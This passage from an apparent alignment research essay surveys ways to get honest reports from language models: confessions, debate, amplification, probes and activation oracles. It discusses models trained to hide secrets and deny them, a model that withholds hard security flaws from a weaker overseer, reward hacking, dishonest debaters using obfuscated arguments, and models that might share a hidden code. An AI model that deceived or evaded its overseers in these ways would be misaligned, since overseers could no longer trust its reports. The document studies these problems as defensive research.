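That grader has an easier job than somebody assessing claims about Alice's thoughts, because the grader can compare the confession with the instructions, the answer and any code the model wrote. Researchers tested the method on made-up facts, failures to follow instructions, scheming and reward hacking (earning reward in ways the developers didn't intend). In *Training Large Language Models for Honesty Through Self-Reported Confessions*, arabello reports that the models often admitted to lies or omissions in their main answers. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) calls the method an early proof of concept.

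A developer could also train for honesty in general and hope that it carries over to questions she can't check. This approach did best in Anthropic's comparison of honesty methods, and its most effective version trained models to respond honestly when users encouraged them to deceive. Some of the test models had learned to follow an encrypted secret rule and deny it, and another would answer math questions correctly only if the prompt contained a password. The tests were demanding because the training examples had nothing to do with these secrets. But a developer who didn't know the secret couldn't tell whether the training had made the model reveal it or only made its denials sound more candid.

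### Reasoning that nobody grades

Developers can also grade a reasoning model's answer without showing the grader the working that led to it, so the model earns nothing extra for making the working more convincing. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) discusses this practice. If a grader read the working and penalised every mention of cheating, a model could improve its score by cheating without mentioning it. The working would then become another explanation written for a grader.

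This removes the direct reward for the instrumental policy rather than giving that policy a new judge. But it doesn't reward the intended policy either, because nothing in training encourages the model to write down everything that influenced its answer. The experiments with hints showed that models often leave influences out, and the working can't reveal facts that the model uses without writing them down.

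Pressure to please a judge can return indirectly. The same parameters produce the working and the answer, so training a model to write persuasive answers may also make its working more persuasive. Developers may also train several models, read samples of their working, and release the model whose working worries them least. This selects for working that reassures the developers, even if no grader scored it during training.

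## Can judges be helped to recognise the true explanation?

Most ways of training a model for honesty need a judge to decide which answers to reward. If the judge understood as much as the model does, few falsehoods would look better to her than the truth. She might reach that understanding with help from AI systems that developers have already trained, a second model that argues with the first, or background knowledge found by a search.

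In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe how much the judge needs to know. They are concerned with models that do harm knowingly, not by mistake. Such a model knows what its plan will lead to and that people won't like it. A judge who knew everything the model knew would also foresee the harm and could penalise the plan.

Christiano calls this target ascription universality. A judge is universal with respect to a model if she understands everything the model could reasonably be said to know. Suppose a model predicts that a bridge will fail within ten years, and the judge, using all the help she has, concludes that it won't. She meets the standard if nobody could reasonably find further information that would make a person trust the model over her. She may still be wrong, since the bridge may have a fault that neither she nor the model knows about. The idea is still informal, and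 nobody has shown that a judge can meet the standard in practice.

### Amplification

In iterated amplification, a person works with many copies of a model, and a new model learns to imitate the whole team. Beth Barnes, who worked on these methods with Christiano at OpenAI, described the steps in an interview with Filan. Developers first train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then splits a larger task into parts and gives them to copies of that model. A second model learns to imitate the person and the copies working together. The person can then use the second model as a helper on a still larger task, and so on.

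Suppose she wants to know whether a 1,000-page contract lets a supplier raise its prices. The first model can answer this for a single page. She gives ten copies of it a page each and combines their answers, and the second model learns to answer for all ten pages. The third model can handle 100 pages and the fourth all 1,000. Without the later models, the same work would take 1,111 small tasks: 1,000 to read the pages and 111 to combine answers.

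At each stage, a person with the current model's help can judge the next one, so the judge improves along with the models. Christiano thinks this deals with some of models' most obvious advantages over people, such as speed and experience. But the method depends on splitting the question well. If page 12 defines "price" in an unusual way, a helper who sees only page 700 will misread the word unless somebody asks about definitions.

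### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two models argue for different answers, and the one that persuades the judge earns the reward. The judge may not be able to find a flaw in an argument herself, but the opposing model is more likely to win if it finds the flaw and shows it to her.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example with computer code. One model writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first model defends the function by tracing through it step by step. The second objects to one step, saying that a piece of borrowed code doesn't behave as the first model claims. The first cites the documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can check the version number without reading the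 program.

A debate can settle a very long calculation this way. Suppose one model gives the wrong result for a calculation of a billion steps, and the other can locate the mistake. The second model identifies which half of the calculation contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After 30 rounds, they reach a single step, which the judge can check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with little computing power could settle very hard problems by debate, but they assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power and so could always find the mistake.

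Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, on physics questions that the judges found hard. Dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. For debates between models, the researchers' remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can question this copy, which hasn't seen the rest of the debate and so can't adjust the statement's meaning to fit later arguments.

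They also had to change the scoring. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the correct answer the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer. The dishonest debater then scores about 0.02 points more than the honest one when the claim is true and about 5.3 points less when it is false, so he does worse on average.

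### Judging an explanation by its use

Amplification and debate help a judge to reason. In 2020 Christiano proposed another method, which Barnes later explained under the name imitative generalisation. This method gives the judge background knowledge drawn from more data than she could read.

In Barnes's example, people who don't know dog breeds want to identify the breeds of dogs in photographs. They have a labelled collection in which every husky happens to be on snow, and a new, unlabelled collection in which some huskies are on grass. A network trained on the first collection might learn that a picture with a white bottom half shows a husky. This rule works perfectly on the labelled photographs but misses the huskies on grass in the new ones.

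The developer can instead search for a written description, *z*, that people can use to label photographs. Each candidate gets the score

log Prior(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*).

Prior(*z*) is how probable people think the description is before they see any photographs. P(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability they give to the correct label *y* for photograph *x*, assuming the description is true. The sum covers all the labelled photographs.

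Suppose there are 100 labelled photographs, and we invent some figures for three descriptions (using natural logarithms).

| Description | Plausibility | Probability given to the correct label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a kind of dog | 0.99 | 0.50 | −69.3 |
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | 0.20 | 0.95 | −6.7 |
| A picture with a white bottom half shows a husky | 0.001 | 0.95 | −12.0 |

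The first description is almost certainly true but doesn't help anyone label a photograph. The other two are equally useful on the old photographs, and the second wins because people find it more plausible. People then use it to label a sample of the new photographs, and a final model learns to imitate them on the rest. During the search, nobody has to consider more than one photograph at a time. Models that imitate people's judgements can do most of the scoring, so the search can cover far more descriptions than people could read.

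One commenter asked how imitative generalisation differed from training a model to predict the future and explain its reasoning, and penalising it if the explanation sounded fishy. Barnes replied that nothing in that scheme makes the explanation match the reasoning the model uses. In imitative generalisation, people use the explanation to make the predictions, so an explanation that contributes nothing to them scores badly. Flint's astronomers could have used the same test to rule out the invisible fluid.

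Enough data can also overcome a judge's prejudice. If people think a true description is a million times less plausible than a false one, its score starts 13.8 points lower. Suppose they give the correct answer a probability of 0.9 when they use the true description and 0.8 when they use the false one. The true description then gains about 0.12 points per case and has the higher score after 118 cases. But if both descriptions lead to equally good predictions, more data won't help, and the one people find more plausible will keep the higher score. This would happen with two accounts of Alice's mood that imply she would say the same things.

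### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano's experiments also exposed a problem with debate that they couldn't fix. A dishonest debater can often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error, but neither debater knows where it is.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number used as a challenge in code-breaking. A quick test proves that the number has smaller factors, but nobody has found them. The dishonest debater claims that the number has none, picks a number X, and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but to say which, he would have to make progress on a problem that nobody can solve. If he guesses, the dishonest debater can split the remaining range again.

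The trick also works without large numbers. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false. She then makes two claims, "A is true" and "if A is true, so is F". If A is false, the first claim is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. So exactly one of the two is false, and an opponent who can't tell whether A is true can't tell which. She can defend each claim with two more in the same way, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, only one of them false. A judge who checks 100 of them at random has about a 10% chance of finding the false one.

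Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would make a debate fail, because the honest debater could explain that proving the test correct is much easier than finding factors. But as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every one of the physics questions they were studying. They found no easy way to locate the flaws without examining every claim.

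A judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest arguments can be long too. An expert may see an answer quickly using concepts she has built up over years, but a layperson needs every step spelled out. When Barnes and Christiano started writing out two honest arguments, each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. To side with the honest debater on a single claim, the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of it. If an argument depends on 30 claims that are each 99% likely to be true, and their errors are independent, it has only a 74% chance of being sound.

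The judge therefore sees much the same thing in both cases. One debater says the chance of a flaw is small enough to ignore, and the other says the argument probably has a flaw he can't find. If she always believes the first debater, obfuscated arguments will win, and if she always believes the second, many true arguments will lose. The same problem affects amplification, where a person may split a question into parts that her helpers can't answer. Barnes noted that people can't always tell such a split from a good one without checking the whole tree of questions.

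One reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate begins, so each can search the other's for contradictions and unsupported claims. Barnes agreed that this works for arguments short enough to write down. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, later designed debates in which the honest side can always win with a manageable amount of computation. However, these debates require the debaters to write out the full argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument in this form may be far too long to produce, even when a model can reach the answer in a few steps.

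### Letting the opponent admit doubt

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proposed in 2025, the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, answers a question and splits its argument into smaller claims. A second, the estimator, assigns probabilities to these claims, alone and in combination. The prover then picks one claim and labels the estimator's probability for it as too high, too low or about right. The models repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

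The prover earns a reward for correctly saying which way the estimator is wrong. If the estimator gave the claim a probability *p*, the prover's reward for that round is proportional to

*s* × (*v* − *p*),

where *s* is 1 if the prover says "too low", −1 if it says "too high" and 0 if it says "about right". In the last round, *v* is the person's verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, *v* is the verdict that follows from the estimator's own probabilities for the next set of claims, so the prover can also gain by exposing an inconsistency. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

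Suppose a dishonest prover makes ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator can assign each claim a 90% chance of being true while holding that exactly one is false, so it can consistently reject the whole argument without locating the flaw. If the prover picks a claim and challenges the 90% as too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages zero. Challenging it as too high also averages zero. An honest prover that can tell all ten claims are true would answer "too low" and gain 0.1 every time.

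Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this difference holds more generally under two conditions. The prover must be able to answer correctly every smaller claim that comes up, and its argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong. For a debate with *d* levels, an honest prover that meets both conditions can expect a total reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does. Against any prover, honest or not, some estimator can keep the average reward to at most

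(share of questions answered correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. A prover that lies on 30% of questions can therefore be held to about 70% of what an honest one is sure to get.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate stability with a body of medical research. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears only if at least 50 of those 200 are overturned, so if each has a 1% chance of being fatally flawed, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%. This argument has ρ = 4. In a proof with 200 steps, all of which must hold, a 1% chance of error in each step could make the proof certain to fail. Its ρ is 200, and the honest prover's guaranteed reward becomes too small to be useful in training. They suggest leaving mathematical proofs to software that checks them line by line.

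A dishonest prover can't win with an unstable argument, because the bound on its reward doesn't depend on stability. But an honest prover may lose if it knows the truth and can support it only with an unstable argument. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. She had wanted a way to tell true long, fragile arguments from false ones, and a judge could already stay safe by rejecting both. Her objection seems right, but the new method does show how to use the reward to reject such arguments without the opponent having to find the flaw.

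The proof also shows only that a good enough estimator exists, so training would still have to find one. The proof constructs the estimator by starting with uniform guesses and correcting them wherever the prover could tell them from the truth. Nobody can run this procedure, because every correction requires knowing the truth. The proof's bound on the estimator's size grows as 2 to the power of three times the number of claims per round. For ten claims that factor is about a billion, though a much smaller estimator might be enough in practice. The original main theorem also defined stability incorrectly, an error that three additional authors found and fixed in the July 2026 version.

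Finally, the person's verdict in the last round counts as the truth. One commenter imagined people who always rate negatively worded claims as improbable. A prover could choose its wording to exploit this, and the estimator would lose points for being right. Irving replied that such systematic bias can undermine the method before the debate starts, though some protocols might resist certain biases. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, accordingly lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

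### What happens when models debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite several experiments from 2023 and 2024, including one by Khan and colleagues, as positive signs that debate helps judges reach more accurate verdicts on standard question sets. In most such work, language models act as both debaters and judges. Irving thought the experiments since Barnes and Christiano's had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted to see well-trained human judges who engage closely with the debate, and a higher standard of success. A method can beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin and still be wrong too often to rely on.

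The first attempt to train models with prover-estimator debate failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model with about a billion parameters, as both prover and estimator. The models debated answers to multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Two more capable models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the final claim in place of a person.

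Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates per claim. After every round, Guan and Hou trained the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the judges' verdicts, penalising it by the squared difference between the two. If it gave a false claim a 90% chance of being true, the penalty was 0.81. Every fifth round, they used reinforcement learning to train the prover to find claims where the estimator was wrong and to reach correct final answers. The models didn't learn to argue truthfully. Either the prover learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, or the debates stopped conveying useful information.

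Guan and Hou conclude that a game can reward honesty without ordinary training ever finding the honest way to play it. This is a gap in the theory, which assumes that the estimator learns to respond almost as well as possible to whatever the prover does. They also argue that the models' small size doesn't fully explain the failure. I put less weight on that claim, because before training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, and a model that can't follow the rules is a poor test of the game. The judges were also stronger than the debaters, so the experiment doesn't show whether debate helps a judge who knows less than the debaters.

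A harder test would use questions where the debaters know more than the judge. One commenter on the 2025 proposal suggested asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters can see the textbook's proof but the judge can't, and a dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct. The judge then has to decide which proof a textbook would be likely to use. That depends on mathematical taste, so the judge can't settle it by checking the logic.

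### Knowledge that comes from trial and error

Christiano doubted that debate or amplification could solve the problem alone, even if debate worked as intended. Both produce knowledge by reasoning from what people and their helpers already know. But a model can also learn something simply because it predicted well in training, and he expected that no amount of such reasoning would produce some of this knowledge. He still considered amplification the best concrete strategy available in 2020, and knew of no other approach that made progress on this difficulty.

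A model trained on ten million X-rays might pick out a faint texture that often precedes a disease, without anyone knowing why. Doctors could split the question "Is this patient ill?" into as many parts as they liked and still not find the texture, because it doesn't follow from anything in their textbooks. In a debate, an honest model could only say that the texture has predicted the disease well so far. To check this, the judge would need to go back to the X-rays, which would take her 19 years without a break at one minute each. AI helpers could read them faster, but Barnes thought that searching all the training data again wherever a debate needed it would take a ridiculous amount of computation.

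Imitative generalisation is meant for this kind of knowledge. A description of the texture would score well because people could use it to predict who became ill, even if they had thought the description unlikely beforehand. A month after explaining his doubts about amplification and debate, Christiano wrote that the method might resolve them, but he did not claim that it would work.

The main difficulty is writing the knowledge down. A texture may be hard to describe in words, and everything a large model has learned might fill a text far longer than anyone could read. Christiano first hoped that another model could store this text and that amplification or debate could help people consult it. He later moved away from that idea. He thought the background knowledge would probably have to look much like an ordinary network's parameters to compete with that network, and he wondered whether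 the method merely restated the original problem.

Barnes described a version in which the background knowledge is a network with written labels on its parts. One unit might be labelled as responding to dogs' ears, and the final unit as indicating a husky. People could then use the network without understanding every calculation, but only if the labels were right. If somebody labels a snow detector "husky", the predictions on the old photographs are just as good. To catch the mistake, people would have to look at how the parts connect and notice that snow alone, with no ears, tail or fur, is enough to set off the "husky" unit.

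## Can what a model knows be read from its internal states?

In 2020 Christiano hoped that looking inside a network might reveal which policy the model follows, as well as wrong labels. If people understood what a policy was doing, "even crudely", they might be able to tell the intended policy from the instrumental one. Suppose a developer asks whether Alice is happy. The developer would only need to find out whether the answer came from the model's picture of Alice or its picture of the developer, without deciphering everything the model represents about Alice.

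Christiano had no concrete proposal for doing this or for building it into training, but he wasn't sure what would prevent it either. The two policies may be harder to tell apart than this suggests, because an honest model also has to consider its listener when choosing its words. Still, Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers only feedback about behaviour, so it does not rule out this approach.

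### Search or design

Flint drew a stronger conclusion from Christiano's argument. Machine learning developers write an evaluation procedure and then search for a policy that scores well on it. Flint compared this to a chopstick factory where one department makes sticks of all shapes and sizes and another sends back only a score for each. The method works well when a good result is easier to recognise than to design, as with a program that tells cats from dogs. He thought Christiano had shown that it fails for honesty, because an evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs can't tell an honest model from one that pleases her. People would have to understand how a system reaches its answers. Flint therefore wanted researchers to take design from first principles seriously, which is how engineers produce aeroplanes and microwave ovens.

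Christiano replied that design's success in other fields was a good reason for hope, but that search was far outperforming it in AI. Nobody had a competitive design to imitate, and "design" seemed to him basically another word for finding some way to do it. He was optimistic about design in the long run mainly because AI systems might do the designing, which would let design benefit from large amounts of computing power, as search does. Meanwhile, he preferred to prepare for a world in which search stayed ahead, and said he would turn to design if search began to look hopeless.

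One commenter thought the gap might be small in some areas. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, looked ahead using a procedure people had designed. Its successor, MuZero, relied more on learning and did only somewhat better.

Another commenter raised a more serious problem for design. Even if people design a learning system and understand every part of it, once the system reads a book it contains knowledge that nobody put there and that may be hard to inspect. The commenter was working on a system with a hand-written learning procedure and still found inaccessible information a very hard problem. Flint agreed that a well-designed system would probably use search internally to make sense of what it observes.

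This objection seems right. Developers already know every step of the procedure that trains a network, but this doesn't tell them what the network has learned about Alice. Even a designed system that learns for itself will hold knowledge that people need some way to read.

### Probes

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The most common kind is linear, and gives the probability

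*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results.

Suppose there are only two activations, the weights are 2 and −1, and *b* is 0. A statement with activations 1.5 and 0.5 gets a total of 2.5, which σ converts to a probability of about 0.92. A statement with activations 0.2 and 1.4 gets a total of −1, which σ converts to about 0.27. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and activations further along it get higher probabilities. If one direction separates true statements from false ones, researchers call it a truth direction.

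To train a probe, a developer runs the model on statements that she knows to be true or false, records the activations, and adjusts the probe's weights until its probabilities match her labels. She can then apply the probe to statements she can't check. The model's own parameters don't change, so this training doesn't reward the model for deceiving her. But if she then trained the model to score well on the probe, the model could be rewarded for producing activations that the probe misclassifies.

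Her main difficulty is the same as with the naive training strategy, because the labels again come from people. If the model contains both a direction for the truth and a direction for what people believe, the direction for what people believe fits the labels at least as well. When she asks about Alice's thoughts, the probe's output may reflect what people would believe Alice is thinking.

Using a small probe reduces the risk of detecting what people would believe instead of what the model knows. A linear probe has one weight for each activation, typically a few thousand, so it is too simple to work out what a person would believe. It can detect people's beliefs only if the model already represents them in a form that is easy to read. But a model trained on human writing is likely to represent those beliefs, and a model that follows the instrumental policy has to predict them. A small probe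 therefore gives the least protection with models that follow that policy, which are the most worrying ones.

### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human labels by relying on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They wrote each yes-or-no question in two versions, one answered "yes" and one answered "no", and recorded the model's activations for both. After removing the average difference between the two sets, so that the probe couldn't simply detect the word "yes", they trained it to minimise

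(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1)² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two versions. The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises indecision, since otherwise the probe could give 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 get a penalty of 0.01, two probabilities of 0.5 get 0.25, and the contradictory pair 0.9 and 0.8 gets 1.13.

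Across six models and ten sets of questions, this method was on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when prompts led a model to answer wrongly. This was early evidence that a model's activations can contain a better answer than the one it gives.

However, many things besides truth are consistent in this way. For any rule that answers every question with "yes" or "no", a probe that gives a probability of 1 to the rule's answer and 0 to the other has a penalty of (1 + 0 − 1)² + 0² = 0, the lowest possible. The rule could be "say what is true", "say what a person would believe", or "say yes if the question has an even number of letters".

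Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* and showed that it matters in practice. When they added one of two random words to each question, the search often found a direction that showed which word they had added. When they inserted a fictional character's opinion, the search could find a direction that tracked that opinion instead of the right answer. The search seems to pick up whatever is most prominent in the activations, which may not be what the model takes to be true.

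Burns had hoped that a network would contain only a few features that behave as consistently as truth does, so that people could find them all and then work out which one represented the model's own view. But one of these features would probably represent the model's prediction of what people believe, and the developer would still have to tell that apart from what the model believes.

### Models that know more than they say

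To test whether a probe detects truth, researchers need a model that gives wrong answers even though it knows the right ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. Their "quirky" models answered correctly in one context and made systematic mistakes in another. The researchers trained probes only in the first context, using correct labels, and tested them in the second.

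The measure of success was how often a probe ranked a true statement above a false one. The best type of probe closed 89% of the gap in this score between contexts where the models answered truthfully and those where they didn't, and 75% on questions harder than any in the probe's training. The probes worked best on the middle layers, where the right answer was often readable even when the model went on to give a wrong one.

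The result on harder questions is encouraging, because a developer would want to train a probe on easy questions and use it on ones she can't answer. But these models acquired their quirk in a short round of training after they had learned most of what they knew. Their mistakes also followed simple rules rather than predictions of what a misled person would believe. A probe may easily separate the truth from a recently added quirk but still confuse the truth with human opinion, which a model learns about throughout its training.

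In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied models that had a secret and denied having it. The secret was a word, an instruction or the gender of the user, and each model used it when answering other questions. A smaller model, the auditor, had to guess the secret. Some methods gave the auditor information from inside the secretive model, such as words associated with its activations. Others used only the text that the model received and produced.

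Information from inside the models generally improved the auditor's guesses. The same kind of information from a model without the secret gave little or no help, so the improvement came mostly from the secret itself. But the best outside methods did even better, succeeding more than 90% of the time with two of the three kinds of secret. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may contain nothing to read.

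Every method that reads activations is limited to the information those activations represent. Suppose a developer asks whether Alice is happy, and the model answers by predicting what the developer would believe, without computing how Alice feels. No probe could find Alice's feelings in those activations. The developer would do better to examine the model while it is predicting what Alice will say, because representing her feelings would help with that prediction.

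These models were also fairly easy to build, since each learned its secret in one round of training, and a patient questioner might have found out the secret through ordinary conversation. In an earlier version of the experiment, training left such strong traces of the secret word that methods for reading activations looked unrealistically effective. Researchers who test a probe on a specially trained model may be measuring how much evidence the training left behind.

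*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements for a better test model. The model should withhold only what its overseer wouldn't find, keep withholding it when people try to recover it, and still have the knowledge. Without the last requirement, researchers could mistake a model that has forgotten something for one that is hiding it.

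Their model looks for security flaws in computer code and reports to a weaker model, which stands in for a human overseer.

| Model | Easy flaws reported | Hard flaws reported |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | 90.5% | 7.8% |
| Original model | 98.0% | 71.2% |
| Model trained to withhold hard flaws | 92.5% | 0.0% |

The final model named the hard flaws in its private reasoning about as often as the original model did, so it had kept the knowledge. But it never reported one when questioned. Further training in the main tests raised its reporting rate to at most 7.8%, although longer training eventually broke down the withholding.

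This comes closer to Christiano's problem than a secret word does, because the model hides what its overseer is unlikely to discover. It still differs in two important ways. First, the researchers defined "hard" by the type of flaw, so the model may have learned which types to leave out rather than how to estimate what its overseer knows. Second, the model spelled out the flaws it was hiding in its written reasoning, which anyone with access could read. Finke and colleagues did not try any method that reads activations, so it is still untested whether a probe would find the flaws without the written reasoning.

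### Asking another model

A probe answers only the question its developer trained it on. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues wanted a tool that would answer any question (*Activation Oracles*, 2025). Their activation oracle is a language model that takes in another model's activations and a question in English, and replies in English.

To give it the activations, the researchers put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt. After the oracle's second layer, they change its own activations *h* at each placeholder to

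*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖,

where *v* is the list of activations from the model under study and ‖ ‖ means length. If *h* has length 10 and *v* has length 200, the formula shrinks *v* to length 10 before adding it. The oracle therefore receives all activations at a similar strength, whichever layer they came from.

The oracle's training data consisted of about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received. Others were yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, including "Is this statement true?" In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words before or after the point where the researchers recorded the activations.

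Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models with secrets, which hadn't been part of the oracles' training. An oracle found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations, and the hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On two of the three kinds of secret, it did at least as well as the best outside methods. In another test, an oracle had to help identify how further training had changed a model, using the difference between the model's activations before and after. It did about as well as a specialised method and typically recognised the subject of the training, such as risky financial advice.

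The researchers also tested the oracles on facts about 100 invented people. They first trained a model on biographies of these people, then gave the oracle the activations for a sentence containing only a person's name and asked it, for example, about that person's favourite food. Oracles for three openly available models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. Because the facts were invented, the oracles couldn't have learned them beforehand and must have read something from the activations. But the openly available models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, so asking a model works much better than using an oracle if the model will answer.

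Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrongly and don't indicate how confident they are. An oracle also doesn't show how it reached its answer, so a developer who can't check the answer has another unexplained output to interpret.

### Whose knowledge does the oracle report?

An oracle could answer correctly without learning anything about what the other model knows. If it can tell from that model's activations that the text mentioned the United States, it can answer a question about the country's currency from its own general knowledge.

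*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier methods of turning activations into words, only one of which trains the model that reads the activations. It used six sets of general-knowledge questions to compare both methods with a model that saw the original text but no activations.

| What answered the questions | Average accuracy, Llama 3.1 | Average accuracy, Ministral |
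|---|---|---|
| Reader trained on activations | 64% | 61% |
| Untrained reader of activations | 38% | 27% |
| Model given only the text | 64% | 68% |

The model with only the text did as well or better, so success on these questions doesn't show that a reader has discovered what another model knows. Li and colleagues also ran controlled experiments with pairs of models that knew different things. When the reader knew something the other model didn't, it often reported its own knowledge as if it had come from the other model's activations.

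An oracle could fail in this way with Alice's thoughts. It might recover her words from the activations, guess how someone who said them would probably feel, and present the guess as the other model's view. The developer would get a plausible account of Alice that didn't faithfully reflect what the other model represented.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, designed tests in which the surrounding words gave an activation oracle no help. In one, a model received either a complete puzzle or one with a key fact missing. The researchers chose 54 phrases that could appear in the model's reasoning in either case, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle the activations for each phrase under both conditions. For 53 of the 54 phrases, the oracle gave the same verdict under both conditions on whether information was missing. It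 never correctly identified the missing fact.

The oracle's answers were often vague or invented. When the model was working on a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle's answer was that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid. On politically sensitive subjects that some Chinese models lie about, the oracle did as well or better when it was given no activations, because it had been built from one of those models and already contained the facts.

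Jakkli and colleagues also compared how well an oracle and a probe detected when a user's opinion had influenced a model's answer. The probe scored 77% and the oracle 60%, while guessing would score 50%. This is weak evidence for probes, because the researchers tested the probe on the examples they had trained it on.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the oracle's training data and gave it activations from several layers at once. Its score on a set of tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance. They also found that some oracles answered "no" to almost everything, so their accuracy understated how well they could tell cases apart. On one test, an oracle was right only 50% of the time, but its probabilities for "yes" still separated the two kinds of case well, scoring 0.83 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. The bias toward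 "no" can't fully explain the earlier poor results, because Jakkli and colleagues had used the same kind of measure. Bauer and colleagues report that their improved oracles still hallucinate frequently and that, even after extra training on particular tasks, they do no better at those tasks than simple linear probes.

Asking a question several times can reduce wrong answers. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question about a secret word and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, though only 19.4% of the questions still had an answer. This method removes guesses that vary between attempts, but an oracle that had learned to report what people would believe might give the same wrong answer every time.

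This danger is greater for oracles than for linear probes, because oracles are full language models and can predict what a person would think. An oracle trained on human answers to "Is this statement true?" could learn to detect whether the other model represents the statement as true, or it could learn to recover the statement from the activations and predict a person's answer.

A newer method needs no human answers about what the activations mean. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. One describes a set of activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, although the training rewarded only accurate reconstruction. They also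 report that, in a test, automated auditors investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with this tool than without it.

This removes the direct reward for agreeing with people, which is an advance over training on human labels. But the two models could develop a hidden code, as a reporter rewarded for helping another AI might. They would score equally well if "she is calm" consistently stood for activations that represent fear. The describing model starts with ordinary English and would have to learn such a code, so keeping the usual meanings may be easier. The reconstruction score doesn't require the usual meanings, however, and nobody can directly check whether the models have kept them when the facts are inaccessible.

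### Has the reason changed?

In 2022, Christiano and the Alignment Research Center proposed mechanistic anomaly detection as another approach to the ELK problem. Developers check whether the model produced an output for the usual reason, without having to translate what it knows into human terms.

In the vault example, the developers collect cases where they are confident that the diamond was safe. In these cases, the AI predicted that the camera would show a diamond, normally because it expected the diamond to be there. The developers then consider a new plan for which the AI also predicts a picture of a diamond. If the plan involves showing the camera a fake, the AI makes this prediction for a different reason. A detector that picked up the difference could warn the developers even if nobody had thought of that kind of tampering.

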